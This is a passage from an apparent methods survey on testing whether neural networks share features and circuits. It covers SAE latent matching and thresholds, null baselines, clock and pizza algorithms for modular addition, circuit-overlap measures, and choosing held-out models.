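mⱼ = maxₖ ⟨dⱼ, d′ₖ⟩

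Matching each latent to its most similar counterpart is quick and gives every latent its own score, but several latents can have the same counterpart. One-to-one matching prevents this. Researchers usually compute it with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the pairing with the highest total similarity.

Suppose that latents A1 and A2 have cosines of 0.90 and 0.80 with B1, and of 0.20 and 0.30 with B2. Best-match search pairs both with B1 and, at a threshold of 0.7, counts both as shared. The Hungarian algorithm pairs A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, because the cosines of these pairs sum to 1.20 and those of the alternative sum to 1.00. Only A1 then counts as shared.

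The Hungarian algorithm also has a weakness, because it maximizes total similarity without applying the threshold. If A1 and A2 had cosines of 0.71 and 0.69 with B1, and 0.69 and 0.10 with B2, it would pair A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 for a total of 1.38. Neither pair would reach the 0.7 threshold, even though A1 and B1 do. Peng and colleagues avoid this by first discarding every pair below the threshold, then finding the largest possible number of one-to-one matches. They also report a stricter count, which includes a pair only if neither latent has another candidate above the threshold.

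For SAEs of the same size, the choice of matching method has made little difference in practice. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the two methods' sets of matched latents overlapped by 97.8 percent. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that switching methods changed their baseline sharing rates for the 50 most important latents by less than 0.3 percentage points. The choice probably matters more when the SAEs differ in size, because a one-to-one method must leave some latents of the larger SAE unmatched, including any that arose when a broad latent split into narrower ones.

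Suvorikova and colleagues replace the yes-or-no pairing with a transport plan, which can divide a latent among several counterparts. Each latent starts with a share of the SAE's total energy, where a latent's energy is its average squared activity. The plan P sends the energy of one SAE's latents to the other's while minimising

Σⱼₖ Pⱼₖ · 2(1 − ρ_act(j, k)) + ε KL(P ‖ a ⊗ b)

where *a* and *b* are the two lists of energy shares, which P must respect. The sum charges more for moving energy between latents with dissimilar activity. The other term measures how far P is from simply spreading the energy in proportion to those shares, and ε sets how strongly the plan favours such spreading.

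In one example, two latents from different SAEs were both most active on the words "mom", "dad" and "my". The plan sent 98.75 percent of one latent's energy to the other, but this made up only 54.76 percent of the energy that the other received. Best-match search would have given only one similarity score, which would have hidden the asymmetry. A drawback of the plan is that researchers must fix another setting, ε, in advance.

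### Where the 0.7 threshold comes from

Many studies count two latents as the same if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) used this threshold for a different purpose in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They wanted to know whether a latent in a large SAE carried information that a smaller SAE on the same layer had missed. They added latents one at a time from an SAE with 1,536 latents to one with 768 and measured the reconstruction error.

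Latents with a best cosine below 0.7 tended to reduce the error, so they added something new. Latents above 0.7 tended to increase the error, because the SAE now represented the same information twice. Testing every combination would have taken too much computation, so Leask and colleagues used the cosine as a substitute. An earlier workshop abstract, *Stitching Sparse Autoencoders of Different Sizes*, had called the cosine a "cheap proxy".

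This is the closest thing to a justification for 0.7, but it applies to SAEs trained on GPT-2 small. For Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, Leask and colleagues set the threshold at 0.4. They said both thresholds came from their "exploratory analysis".

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, arrived at 0.7 in another way. They trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They used the same data in the same order and varied only the SAEs' seeds. Because the underlying network was the same, both SAEs had the same features to find.

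Paulo and Belrose ran the Hungarian algorithm twice, once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. The cosines of the matched pairs formed two clusters. The average cosine was 0.72 where the two matchings agreed on the partner and 0.33 where they disagreed. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. The two SAEs shared 42 percent of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, a larger language model from Meta, the figure was 30 percent. When they compared nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35 percent of latents still appeared in only one.

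The two clusters are a good reason to use a threshold, but 0.7 is close to the average of the upper cluster rather than in the gap between them. Paulo and Belrose plotted how the shared fraction changes with the threshold, so readers can see the effect of choosing a different one. They also gave examples in which pairs of latents above 0.7 had nearly identical descriptions and pairs below it had unrelated ones. These examples can't confirm the threshold, because below 0.7 they deliberately chose pairs in which one latent had a good description and the other a poor one.

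Most later researchers took the 0.7 figure from one of these two papers. Gerasimov and colleagues cite Leask and colleagues for it. Peng and colleagues took it from Paulo and Belrose, as did Cho, Oh and colleagues in *FaithfulSAE* (2025). *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) applies it to an SAE with only 15 latents and reports that 93.3 percent of them matched across seeds on average. None of these works derives 0.7 from a target rate of false matches.

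Using the same threshold does not make results comparable either. With a threshold of 0.7, Cho and colleagues found that SAEs trained on Llama 3.1 8B with different seeds shared only 9 to 11 percent of their latents. Paulo and Belrose used the same threshold on Llama 3 8B and found about three times as much overlap, but the two groups trained their SAEs on different data and with different settings.

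The amount of training alone can greatly affect how many latents match. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on less data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. In one set-up for Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents that passed a strict matching test rose from 2 percent with 5 million tokens to 29 percent with 50 million. Reconstruction at the smaller amounts was already close to the reference's. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that encoder and decoder matchings can pair a latent with the same partner even when neither cosine is high, so agreement on a partner can't replace a threshold.

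Some conclusions hold across different thresholds. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the threshold for several types of SAE and found that raising it always reduced the number of stable latents but did not change how the types ranked by reproducibility. Results at a threshold of 0.7 can therefore support the claim that one type of SAE is more reproducible than another, but they are much weaker evidence that "most" latents recur.

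Paulo and Belrose's result has the same consequence for universality as Mahale's had for circuits. If two SAEs trained on the same network share only 30 percent of their latents, then two networks could have identical features even if their SAEs also share only 30 percent. The within-network comparison must use the same type of SAE and the same amount of training as the between-network comparison.

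### Setting a threshold from a null baseline

A threshold has a clearer meaning if it comes from the scores that the same search produces when there is nothing to find. The simplest null baseline consists of random directions. In *d* dimensions, the cosine between two random directions averages zero and typically differs from it by about 1/√*d*. If *p* is the chance that one random direction has a cosine above *t* with a given latent, then the chance that the best of *n* candidates exceeds *t* is

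1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table below applies this to two sizes of SAE. A "chance match" is a latent whose highest cosine similarity with any of the random directions exceeds the threshold.

| Candidates and dimensions | Typical size of one cosine | Average best cosine | Chance matches at a threshold of 0.5 | Threshold that allows 1 percent chance matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 candidates in 512 dimensions | 0.044 | 0.16 | Practically none | 0.20 |
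| 2,048 candidates in 64 dimensions | 0.125 | 0.42 | About 2 percent of latents | 0.52 |

A best cosine of 0.5 is therefore far beyond chance in 512 dimensions, but only a little above the average best score in 64. In 64 dimensions, about 46 of 2,048 latents would reach 0.5 by chance. A common shortcut estimates the best cosine as √(2 ln *n* / *d*), which gives 0.18 for 512 dimensions and 0.49 for 64. Both estimates are too high, so calculating *p* exactly or simulating the search is safer.

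A threshold of 0.7 is well above both of these baselines. But trained latents can resemble each other more than random directions do, for reasons that have little to do with a shared feature.

Delisle and Tan describe one such reason. In the middle layers of the ten language models they studied, a single direction accounts for 70 to 99.9 percent of the variation in activations, because a few coordinates take extremely large values. If two latents have squared cosines of *a*ⱼ and *a*ₖ with that direction, and point the same way along it, the direction adds √(*a*ⱼ*a*ₖ) to their cosine similarity. If *a*ⱼ and *a*ₖ were both 0.7, the latents would have a cosine of about 0.7 even if their remaining components were unrelated. Two random directions in a space of several hundred dimensions would almost never have a cosine that high.

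The same direction can also prevent matches. Delisle and Tan found that different SAEs rebuild it from different sets of partly aligned latents. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 latents with the largest effect on the model's predictions had no counterpart in another run at a threshold of 0.7, compared with about 27 of 50 latents picked at random. In the affected models, removing the dominant direction before training the SAEs raised the share of top latents with a counterpart from between 4 and 39.5 percent to between 73 and 99.5 percent. A plan should therefore state whether the researchers will remove such a direction.

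Shared starting points are another source of spurious similarity. Paulo and Belrose learned from the Gemma Scope team that all of its SAEs began from the same random seed. They suspect this is why other researchers found such good matches between SAEs on neighbouring layers.

Activation similarity has its own chance level, which depends on how often the latents are active. If two latents are either on or off, independently of each other, and are on for fractions *f* and *g* of the inputs, their activation similarity is √(*fg*). Two such latents score 0.5 if each is on for half the inputs, and 0.001 if each is on for one input in a thousand. An ordinary correlation subtracts the averages first, so it would be 0 in both cases.

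For these reasons, researchers need a baseline made from trained SAEs or real activations. Several are available, and each excludes a different explanation.

| Null baseline | What it keeps from the real comparison | What a clearly higher score excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | The number of candidates and dimensions | Luck in a large search |
| Shuffled pairs of trained latents | The trained directions | A test that almost any two latents would pass |
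| Principal components, the directions along which activations vary most | The overall shape of the activations | Similarity that comes only from similar data |
| SAEs trained on a network with random weights | The architecture, the inputs and the SAE training | Matches that require no learning by the network |

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* uses shuffled pairs as a baseline, and none of the 4,608 shuffled pairs passed its ablation test. This baseline suits the ablation test because the test was run after the features had been matched. It would set too low a bar for the matching itself, which picks the best-scoring of thousands of candidates, because a shuffled pair gives the score of only one arbitrary candidate.

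Peng and colleagues compared SAEs trained on different collections of text, with principal components as a baseline. Between 26 and 59 percent of SAE latents had a counterpart at the 0.7 threshold. At most 15 percent of principal components did, and usually about 1 percent or less. Most of the overlap between SAEs therefore did not come from the collections' general similarity.

For universality, the most informative baseline is usually a network with random weights. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their SAE training on an untrained GPT-2 and compared how many latents recurred across seeds. In their main experiment, they trained 96 SAEs on the trained GPT-2 and counted a latent as stable if it reappeared in at least 95 percent of the others. About half of the latents were stable at a threshold of 0.7. In the untrained network, the stable share fell sharply over a wide range of thresholds.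 Researchers still need this baseline when latents have convincing descriptions, because many latents from the untrained network also scored highly on how well a written description predicted their activity.

To turn such a baseline into a threshold, researchers can run the full search on SAEs from several untrained copies of the network, record each latent's best score, and set the threshold at the value that only 1 percent of these scores exceed. They should do this before looking at the trained networks, and include every step of the real comparison, such as fitting a map between activation spaces.

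Two latents can score above the null without being the same. In 512 dimensions, a cosine of 0.25 is well above chance for random directions, but two directions with that cosine share only about 6 percent of their squared length. Researchers therefore need a second, higher threshold for a close match. They can base it on the scores of pairs they have good reason to regard as the same, such as latents that recur in nearly every SAE trained on one network.

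### Verdicts with more than two levels

With two bars, some results will fall between them. A study of fruit flies shows how researchers can decide in advance what to say about such results. In *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used connectomes, which are complete wiring diagrams of nervous tissue, to simulate the networks of neurons that control the legs. They asked which features of the activity depend on the fly's actual wiring. For each of two connectomes, MaleCNS and MANC, they made 30 rewired networks as a null baseline, in six families of five. Some families kept much more of the original structure than others.

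Their main score measured how strongly neurons for opposing muscles take turns. Before they saw most of the results, they defined three levels:

- **Strong:** the real network scores higher than all 30 rewired networks, and exceeds the median of every family by at least 0.15.
- **Moderate:** the real network scores higher than every network in at least five of the six families, and exceeds the median of every family.
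- **Weak:** anything else.

They also specified that the second connectome would count as a replication if it reached at least the moderate level.

MaleCNS scored 0.312 in the main time window, and no rewired version scored above 0.144, which made the result strong. MANC scored 0.173, and no rewired version scored above 0.084. But MANC's lead over the median of one family of rewired networks was 0.134, just short of the 0.15 needed for a strong result, so Guan and colleagues reported it as moderate. If 0.15 had been the only threshold, they would have had to call this a failure or argue afterwards that 0.134 was close enough.

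Guan and colleagues acknowledge that their pre-specification was "only partly blind". When they recorded the levels, they had already run the real MaleCNS network, one family of rewired networks and three networks from another, so they knew roughly how well the real wiring scored when they chose the margin of 0.15. They had not yet seen results from the four families that keep the most structure and are therefore the hardest to beat. The real MANC network is also absent from their list of earlier results, which makes its moderate result a cleaner test than the MaleCNS result. Their disclosure is a useful model because readers can judge which comparisons the earlier results could have influenced.

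The levels have two shortcomings that a study of universality should avoid. The "weak" level includes cases where the real network scores below all of its rewired versions, which would be evidence against the claim. The families are also small. With five rewired networks in a family, the real one would rank first by chance one time in six.

Under a rule adapted for features, a match could count as close if its score passes the bar set by known matches, and as partial if it passes only the threshold from the null baseline. The match would count as absent if its score stays below that threshold even though the same search finds the feature in a second SAE trained on the original network. If the search doesn't find the feature there either, the result is inconclusive, because there is no evidence that the method can find the feature where it is known to exist.

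## When do two circuits count as the same?

Researchers have to decide how much detail a match requires before they ask whether two networks share a circuit. Modular addition is the best case to study because researchers have closely examined small networks that perform it and have still disagreed about whether those networks share a method.

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours ends at 1, so 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12). A network doing modular addition receives two whole numbers *a* and *b*, each from 0 to *n* − 1, and must output the remainder of *a* + *b* divided by *n*. It computes a score, called a logit, for each possible answer *c* and outputs the *c* with the highest logit.

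### One algorithm for many groups

Nanda and colleagues had found that a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, did addition modulo 113 by placing the numbers on a circle and adding their angles. Chughtai and colleagues argued that this was one case of a more general algorithm. Addition modulo *n* is an example of a group, which is roughly a set of elements with a well-behaved rule for combining any two of them. The reorderings of a list also form a group, because doing one reordering after another gives a third. Mathematicians can represent the elements of a group as matrices, so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

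1. Convert *a* and *b* into matrices ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(*ab*), the matrix for the combined element.
3. Score each possible answer *c* by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(*ab*)ρ(*c*⁻¹), which is highest when *c* = *ab*.

For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is 2 cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*n*). The whole number *k* is the frequency, which sets how many times the numbers wrap around the circle. A network can use several frequencies at once.

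The main network that Chughtai and colleagues studied learned to combine the 120 reorderings of five objects, which form a group called S₅. Two matrix representations accounted for 84.8 percent of the variance in its logits. Removing the more important matrix product from the neurons' activations raised the network's error from almost zero to above the level of random guessing. The researchers then found similar evidence in two architectures trained on seven groups, with four seeds for each combination of architecture and group.

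They also made a prediction that failed. A group has several matrix representations, and they expected networks trained on S₅ to use matrices no larger than 4 by 4, the smallest size that can solve the task alone. Across 50 seeds, networks often learned 5-by-5 matrices alongside the smaller ones or instead of them.

### Clocks, pizzas and cosets

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) soon gave a counterexample in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They trained two similar transformers on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention and used the method that Nanda's group had described, which Zhong's group named the clock. The other had constant attention weights, so it could not use attention to multiply the two inputs together. It still gave the right answers, using a method they named the pizza.

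Both methods start with the numbers on a circle. The clock adds the two angles, which requires multiplication. The pizza takes the midpoint between the two points. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is closest to. This fails when the two points are on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then near the centre, where all the lines meet. The logits for one frequency are

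clock: cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*n*)

pizza: |cos(π*k*(*a* − *b*)/*n*)| · cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*n*)

The extra factor makes the correct answer's logit depend on the difference between *a* and *b*. Zhong and colleagues measured this dependence with distance irrelevance, which divides the typical spread of the correct logits among inputs with the same difference by their spread over all inputs. The measure is near 0 if the difference determines the logit and near 1 if it has no influence. The network with constant attention scored 0.17 and the other scored 0.85. When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention between these two extremes, networks switched from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm, and wider networks switched at higher attention strengths.

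The cut-off between the two methods was loose. Zhong and colleagues describe typical pizzas as scoring from 0 to 0.4 and typical clocks from 0.4 to 1, but they used 0.6 to sort their runs. A network that scored 0.5 would be a clock by the first standard and a pizza by the second. The comparison also left out most of the networks, because only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers and at most 12 percent of the deeper ones arranged the numbers in circles. The rest used lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study.

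Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, challenged the general algorithm more directly. They copied the set-up that Chughtai and colleagues had used for S₅ and concluded that the networks used a different algorithm, one based on cosets, which are equal-sized blocks that a group divides into. For example, one coset contains every reordering that sends item 1 to position 5. A neuron can test for this coset by adding a value that depends on the first reordering to a value that depends on the second. The sum is zero exactly when the combined reordering is in the coset. With enough of these tests, the network can identify the answer.

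Most of the evidence that the networks multiply matrices fitted the coset account equally well, because activity that follows cosets also looks concentrated on a few matrix representations. Stander and colleagues looked for the multiplication itself and found it only in the trivial case where each matrix is a single number, 1 or −1.

Stander and colleagues also ran a test on which the coset and matrix accounts differ. The neurons in these networks replace negative sums with zero, so a zero can mean either that the values cancelled or that their sum was negative. They made the neurons output the absolute value instead, so that only a sum of zero gives zero. This change should help the networks if they test for cosets, but the matrix account gives no reason to expect improvement. Across 128 networks, accuracy rose to 100 percent and the remaining error fell far below its original level.

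### An abstract algorithm for modular addition

By 2025, researchers had described several methods for closely related tasks. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) proposed that the known solutions to modular addition all carry out one abstract algorithm. They compare it to a standard graph-search algorithm, which programmers can implement with different data structures.

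The algorithm is an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By this theorem, the remainders after dividing by 7 and by 13 identify any number below 91. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number is 10. A network can't split a prime such as 59 in this way, but it can do something similar. Each neuron has a frequency and is active for a set of answers that lie close together once the circle is rearranged to suit that frequency. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. One neuron narrows the answer down only roughly, but neurons with several frequencies together favour the correct one.

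They also proved how many frequencies are enough. If a network uses *m* frequencies picked at random, then with probability at least *q* the correct logit beats every other by more than a fraction δ of its own value, provided that

*m* > (2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2*q*)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For a margin of 10 percent and a probability of 95 percent, six frequencies are enough when *n* is 59, and nine are enough when *n* is 5,900. The required number grows with the logarithm of *n*. The theorem doesn't show that a trained network will use only that many frequencies, so the claim also needed measurements. McCracken and colleagues counted the frequencies in clocks, pizzas and networks without attention as *n* varied over several orders of magnitude, and logarithmic curves fitted the counts closely.

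Earlier work showed that networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable input vectors learn about *n*/2 frequencies. The logarithmic claim therefore covers only networks that have trainable input vectors or more than one hidden layer.

Later work returned to the clock and the pizza. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, studied all the neurons with the same frequency as a group. In the first layer, each neuron's input is close to

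cos(2π*fa*/*n* + φ₁) + cos(2π*fb*/*n* + φ₂)

where *f* is the frequency and the phases φ₁ and φ₂ shift the two waves. They proved that if the phases in each neuron are equal, the group's values over all pairs of inputs form a flat disc, as the pizza method requires. If the phases are independent, the values form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then examined a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Both formed a disc, with two dimensions explaining more than 99 percent of the variance. The clock network's neurons were also most active when *a* and *b* were close together, a pattern that was supposed to identify pizza networks. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but that networks don't learn it in practice. Another architecture, which receives the two input vectors side by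 side, formed a torus.

None of this explains why different seeds use different frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the selection to a lottery-ticket mechanism, in which the network ends up using the frequencies that start with the most favourable random weights. If so, researchers could predict a network's seemingly arbitrary frequencies before training it, then test the prediction.

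### Did the universality claim survive?

One argument that the claim survived is that the counterexample now looks much weaker. The published clock and pizza networks turned out to share a disc, so researchers had exaggerated the difference between them. The abstract algorithm also came with a prediction about how the number of frequencies grows, which the counts could have contradicted, so it is more than a vaguer description. On this view, the networks shared a method all along, and researchers needed several attempts to describe it.

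Someone could argue that the claim has changed since Chughtai and colleagues said that networks multiply matrices. Stander and colleagues looked for this in identical networks and didn't find it. The replacement claim was meant to cover clocks, pizzas and cosets, which were already known. It leaves out the shallow networks known to break the logarithmic pattern. When one architecture formed a torus, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues placed discs and tori in a single class, because a torus can be projected onto a disc. With enough changes like these, any set of networks would have something in common.

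For groups in general, the evidence favours the second reading. The matrix claim failed a direct test on S₅, and the more abstract claim that replaced it remains a conjecture outside modular addition. The case for survival is better for modular addition, mainly because the disc appeared in the networks used as the counterexample. But the proof about discs and tori depends on the structure of the input vectors. Roughly two-thirds of the original one-layer transformers didn't arrange their inputs in circles, so they are the obvious place to look for a new counterexample.

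### Fix the level of description first

Much of this argument was possible because nobody had said in advance which level of detail the claim concerned. Researchers should choose the level before they examine the test networks and name a result that would refute the claim at that level. The table does this for modular addition.

| Level | Claim | What would refute it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
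| Frequencies | All seeds learn the same frequencies | Two seeds with different frequencies | Refuted |
| Operation | All networks add angles by multiplying | A network that solves the task without doing so | Refuted |
| Geometry | Neurons that share a frequency always form a disc | Any other shape | Refuted by one architecture, but true of the published clock and pizza networks |
| Abstract algorithm | The number of frequencies grows with the logarithm of *n* in networks with trainable input vectors or more than one hidden layer | Growth in proportion to *n* in such a network | Supported |
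| Answers | All networks that solve the task give the same answers | Nothing | True by definition |

The level in the last row is too abstract. Any two networks that always add correctly compute the same function, so a claim that they match at that level can't fail. Researchers can test a proposed level by trying to describe a network that solves the task but would not match.

They should also check that their measure would detect such a network. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) does this with artificial logits built from the clock and pizza formulas. A model based on either formula explained 81 percent of the variance in the logits built from the other. Under a rule that counted 80 percent as a match, each set of logits would have passed for the other.

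Distance irrelevance separates the two better. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, networks trained with several learning rules all scored between 0.976 and 0.990, far above the 0.6 cut-off for clocks. That cut-off dates from 2023, before these results, so it could not have been tuned to them. The networks' first layers might still form discs, though, so the label "clock" may describe their outputs better than their internal steps.

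### Five kinds of correspondence

Researchers can list several ways to do modular addition, but they have no such list for most of what a language model does. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five axes along which circuits in different models might correspond. It doesn't specify what would refute a claim on each axis, so the last column gives an example of a refuting result for each.

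| Axis | What the circuits have in common | Example of a refuting result |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Their components do the same job | Ablating the matched heads harms copying in one model but not in the other |
| Developmental | They form at a similar point in training | One forms after 2 billion tokens and the other after 50 billion |
| Positional | They are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth | One is near the input and the other near the output |
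| Relational | They interact with other components in similar ways | An induction head receives its information from a previous-token head in one model only |
| Configurational | They occupy similar regions of weight space or activation space | The weights of matched heads are no more alike than those of random heads |

Trott treats a match on the functional axis as the minimum for calling two circuits the same, and the other axes as extra information. Induction heads match across models on several axes. They appear in models of various sizes, develop at similar times, work with previous-token heads and tend to be at similar relative depths.

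He tested the developmental and positional axes on previous-token heads, which direct attention from each token to the one before it. He used Pythia language models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and nine seeds at each size. At 16 points in training, he gave each model sentences from ten short stories and measured the average share of attention that each head gave to the previous token.

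The heads emerged at nearly the same point in training in all four sizes, after about 1,000 steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. A single curve based only on the training step explained 95 percent of the variance in the strongest head's score across all models. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and reached higher scores. The heads' position varied more than their timing. In the smallest model, they formed in the third layer for some seeds and in the fourth for others, and positions in different sizes shared little beyond a weak tendency towards the middle layers.

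The timing result is less precise than the 95 percent suggests. Pythia has no saved checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, so heads that formed at steps 600 and 900 would look simultaneous. The models were also trained on the same data, which makes similar timing more likely. Trott measured where the heads attend but not what they contribute to the model's predictions. He acknowledges that this leaves the functional axis untested, so by his own minimum standard the study doesn't yet show that the models share a circuit.

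### Shared edges or shared function?

Many circuit studies judge how similar two circuits are by the components or edges they share. Two studies from 2026 show that this can be misleading, even within a single model.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used a copying task. The model reads five random words, a target word and ten distracting words, then the first five words again, and has to produce the target. They varied only how common the words were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a control that mixed them. They found circuits with an automated method that removes edges with little effect on the output. Five Pythia models, five conditions and three independent data samples gave 75 circuits.

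The circuits looked different when compared by their edges. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, circuits from different bands shared on average 37 percent of the edges found in either one. Circuits from separate samples of the same band shared only 39 percent, so nearly all of the difference came from repeating the search. Mahale's comparison of analyses had also found low edge overlap within one model.

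Makou and colleagues then kept only the edges that a model's circuits shared in all five conditions. This core recovered 71.4 percent of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model, but the share fell with each larger model, to 13.7 percent in the largest. Edges shared by at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99 percent of the remaining gap in every model except the smallest, so the decline does not by itself show that large models use different mechanisms for rare and common words. Larger models probably have more interchangeable routes for the same information, and the search picks different ones each time. A rule that requires an edge to appear every time therefore becomes stricter as models grow and as researchers add conditions.

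The functional tests showed little difference. Adding the edges that appeared in only one band's circuit improved accuracy on the other bands 81 to 97 percent as much as it did on that band. In the four larger models, replacing internal activations with those from another band made the output follow the replacement at least 94 percent of the time. Both the edges and the functional tests did show a difference in small transformers that the researchers trained to follow two different rules depending on a cue.

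A claim of shared function also needs a threshold. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words reached 92.1 percent accuracy on common words, but circuits found on common words reached only 71.7 percent on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to the larger size of the rare-word circuits, but the circuits would still count as mismatched if the threshold were 80 percent accuracy in both directions. The scoring rule matters even more. The core's accuracy in the largest model rises by 85 percentage points if researchers keep all the outgoing connections of every component in it, instead of only the selected edges.

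High overlap can mislead too. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits from five language models for six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every part of a model and kept the top 10 percent. A task's circuit consisted of the parts kept for at least half of the examples. They did this separately for large components (attention heads and whole MLP blocks, the layers that process each token on its own) and for individual neurons.

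| | Large components | Individual neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost from ablating a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

The component circuits recurred reliably but were hardly specific to their tasks. Ablating the circuit for Boolean logic or science questions harmed addition about as much as ablating the addition circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP blocks that probably support nearly everything the model does. The neuron circuits were specific to their tasks but changed from one example to the next.

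These figures come from one method of scoring components. A second method gave the same contrast between components and neurons but selected different parts. For the same task, the two methods' component circuits had an average overlap (shared components divided by all components in either circuit) of only 0.23. The first method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. A comparison based on overlap could therefore reflect the search method more than the model.

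Both studies compare circuits within models, so they don't show whether separately trained models share a mechanism. They do show that baselines for edge overlap need to include the overlap between circuits for unrelated tasks, not just repeated searches within one model. Comparing edges between models also requires a way to pair up their components, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary.

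A criterion based on function doesn't require matching individual edges, but it needs its own control. Suppose two models both lose the ability to copy text when researchers ablate their copying circuits. This is weak evidence of a shared circuit if ablating the circuit for an unrelated task hurts copying just as much. A plan could require that, in each model, ablating the copying circuit lowers copying accuracy by at least 20 points more than ablating the unrelated circuit does. The claim of a shared copying circuit fails at the level of function if one model meets this margin and the other repeatedly falls short, even though the same search finds a circuit specific to some other task in both models.

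## Which models should be held out, and how many are enough?

To test a claim that most or all networks share a circuit, researchers need a sample of networks and a statement of which population it represents. They also need held-out models that played no part in forming the hypothesis or choosing the thresholds, because a team that found a circuit in five models already knows that those five will pass.

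### Stating the population

Trott defines a model instance by its architecture, initial parameters and training data. A population, such as "GPT-2 small models trained on this collection of text, with any seed", is then a permitted range for each of these. The population "language models" is much harder to define, and Trott points out that nobody has clear principles for drawing a representative sample from it. He compares this problem to cognitive science's long overreliance on English speakers from Western, industrialised countries.

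A well-known model can also be unrepresentative of models trained the same way. Many of the thousands of papers on BERT, a language model from Google, used the single copy that Google released. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, trained 25 new copies with different initial weights and orders of training data. On most tasks the original performed within the range of the new copies, but it beat all 25 on one test of language understanding and did worse than them on a reading test. Small differences in the training set-up may explain part of this. Either way, a universality claim is about the training procedure, so it needs evidence from more than the one copy Google released.

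The definition also has to include the task. Bugaud's *Which Regular Languages Admit Provably Correct RNN Implementations?* studies small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and update a list of numbers called the hidden state. Some of these networks have a region of hidden states that they can't leave, whatever input follows. Such a region suits a task like "does the string contain *ab*?", where the answer stays yes once it becomes yes, but not "is the number of *a*s even?", where each new *a* changes the answer. Bugaud's method for training networks with such a region succeeded in 350 of 350 cases on tasks of the first kind and in at most 7 percent of cases on the others. A single success rate for recurrent networks in general would therefore mostly reflect the mix of tasks tested.

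### What each kind of held-out model can test

| What is new about the held-out models | Claim they can test |
|---|---|
| Seed | Networks from this exact recipe share the feature |
| Size | The feature recurs across a stated range of sizes |
| Dataset | The feature doesn't depend on one collection of training data |
| Architecture | The feature doesn't depend on one network design |
| Developer | The feature survives many differences at once, including ones nobody has listed |

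New seeds are the easiest test, but they can still refute a claim. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examined the attention heads that help Pythia models work out which meaning of an ambiguous word applies. Across seeds of the 14-million-parameter model, the ability developed along very similar paths, but the layer with the key heads varied. New seeds would therefore have refuted a claim about which layer contains the key heads, but not one about when the ability develops. The researchers also repeated their analyses on a 410-million-parameter Pythia, which tests a separate claim about model size.

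A claim that passes on new seeds may still fail on other models. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, measured how many attention heads GPT-2 small models need for indirect object identification. They replaced the outputs of a set of heads with those from a prompt that has a different answer, and counted the set as sufficient if the model switched to that answer more than 90 percent of the time. In five Stanford models that differed only in seed, the smallest sufficient set had two heads, but in OpenAI's GPT-2 small it had three.

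Someone who had tested only the Stanford models might have concluded that GPT-2 small needs two heads. Comparing them with the OpenAI model doesn't explain why that is wrong, because the OpenAI model comes from a different developer's training run and also handles attention scores slightly differently. Changing one thing at a time would identify the cause, but a model from a new developer is better for testing whether a claim holds at all. Even the agreement between seeds depended on the threshold, since at 95 percent some of the Stanford models also needed three heads.

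Model size can have irregular effects. He and colleagues also tested three Qwen2.5 models on naming a country's capital, which all three did with at least 99.9 percent accuracy. The models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters needed exactly three heads, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model needed exactly two. A team that tested only the smallest and largest models would have been wrong to assume that the middle one also needed three.

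### Keeping models held out

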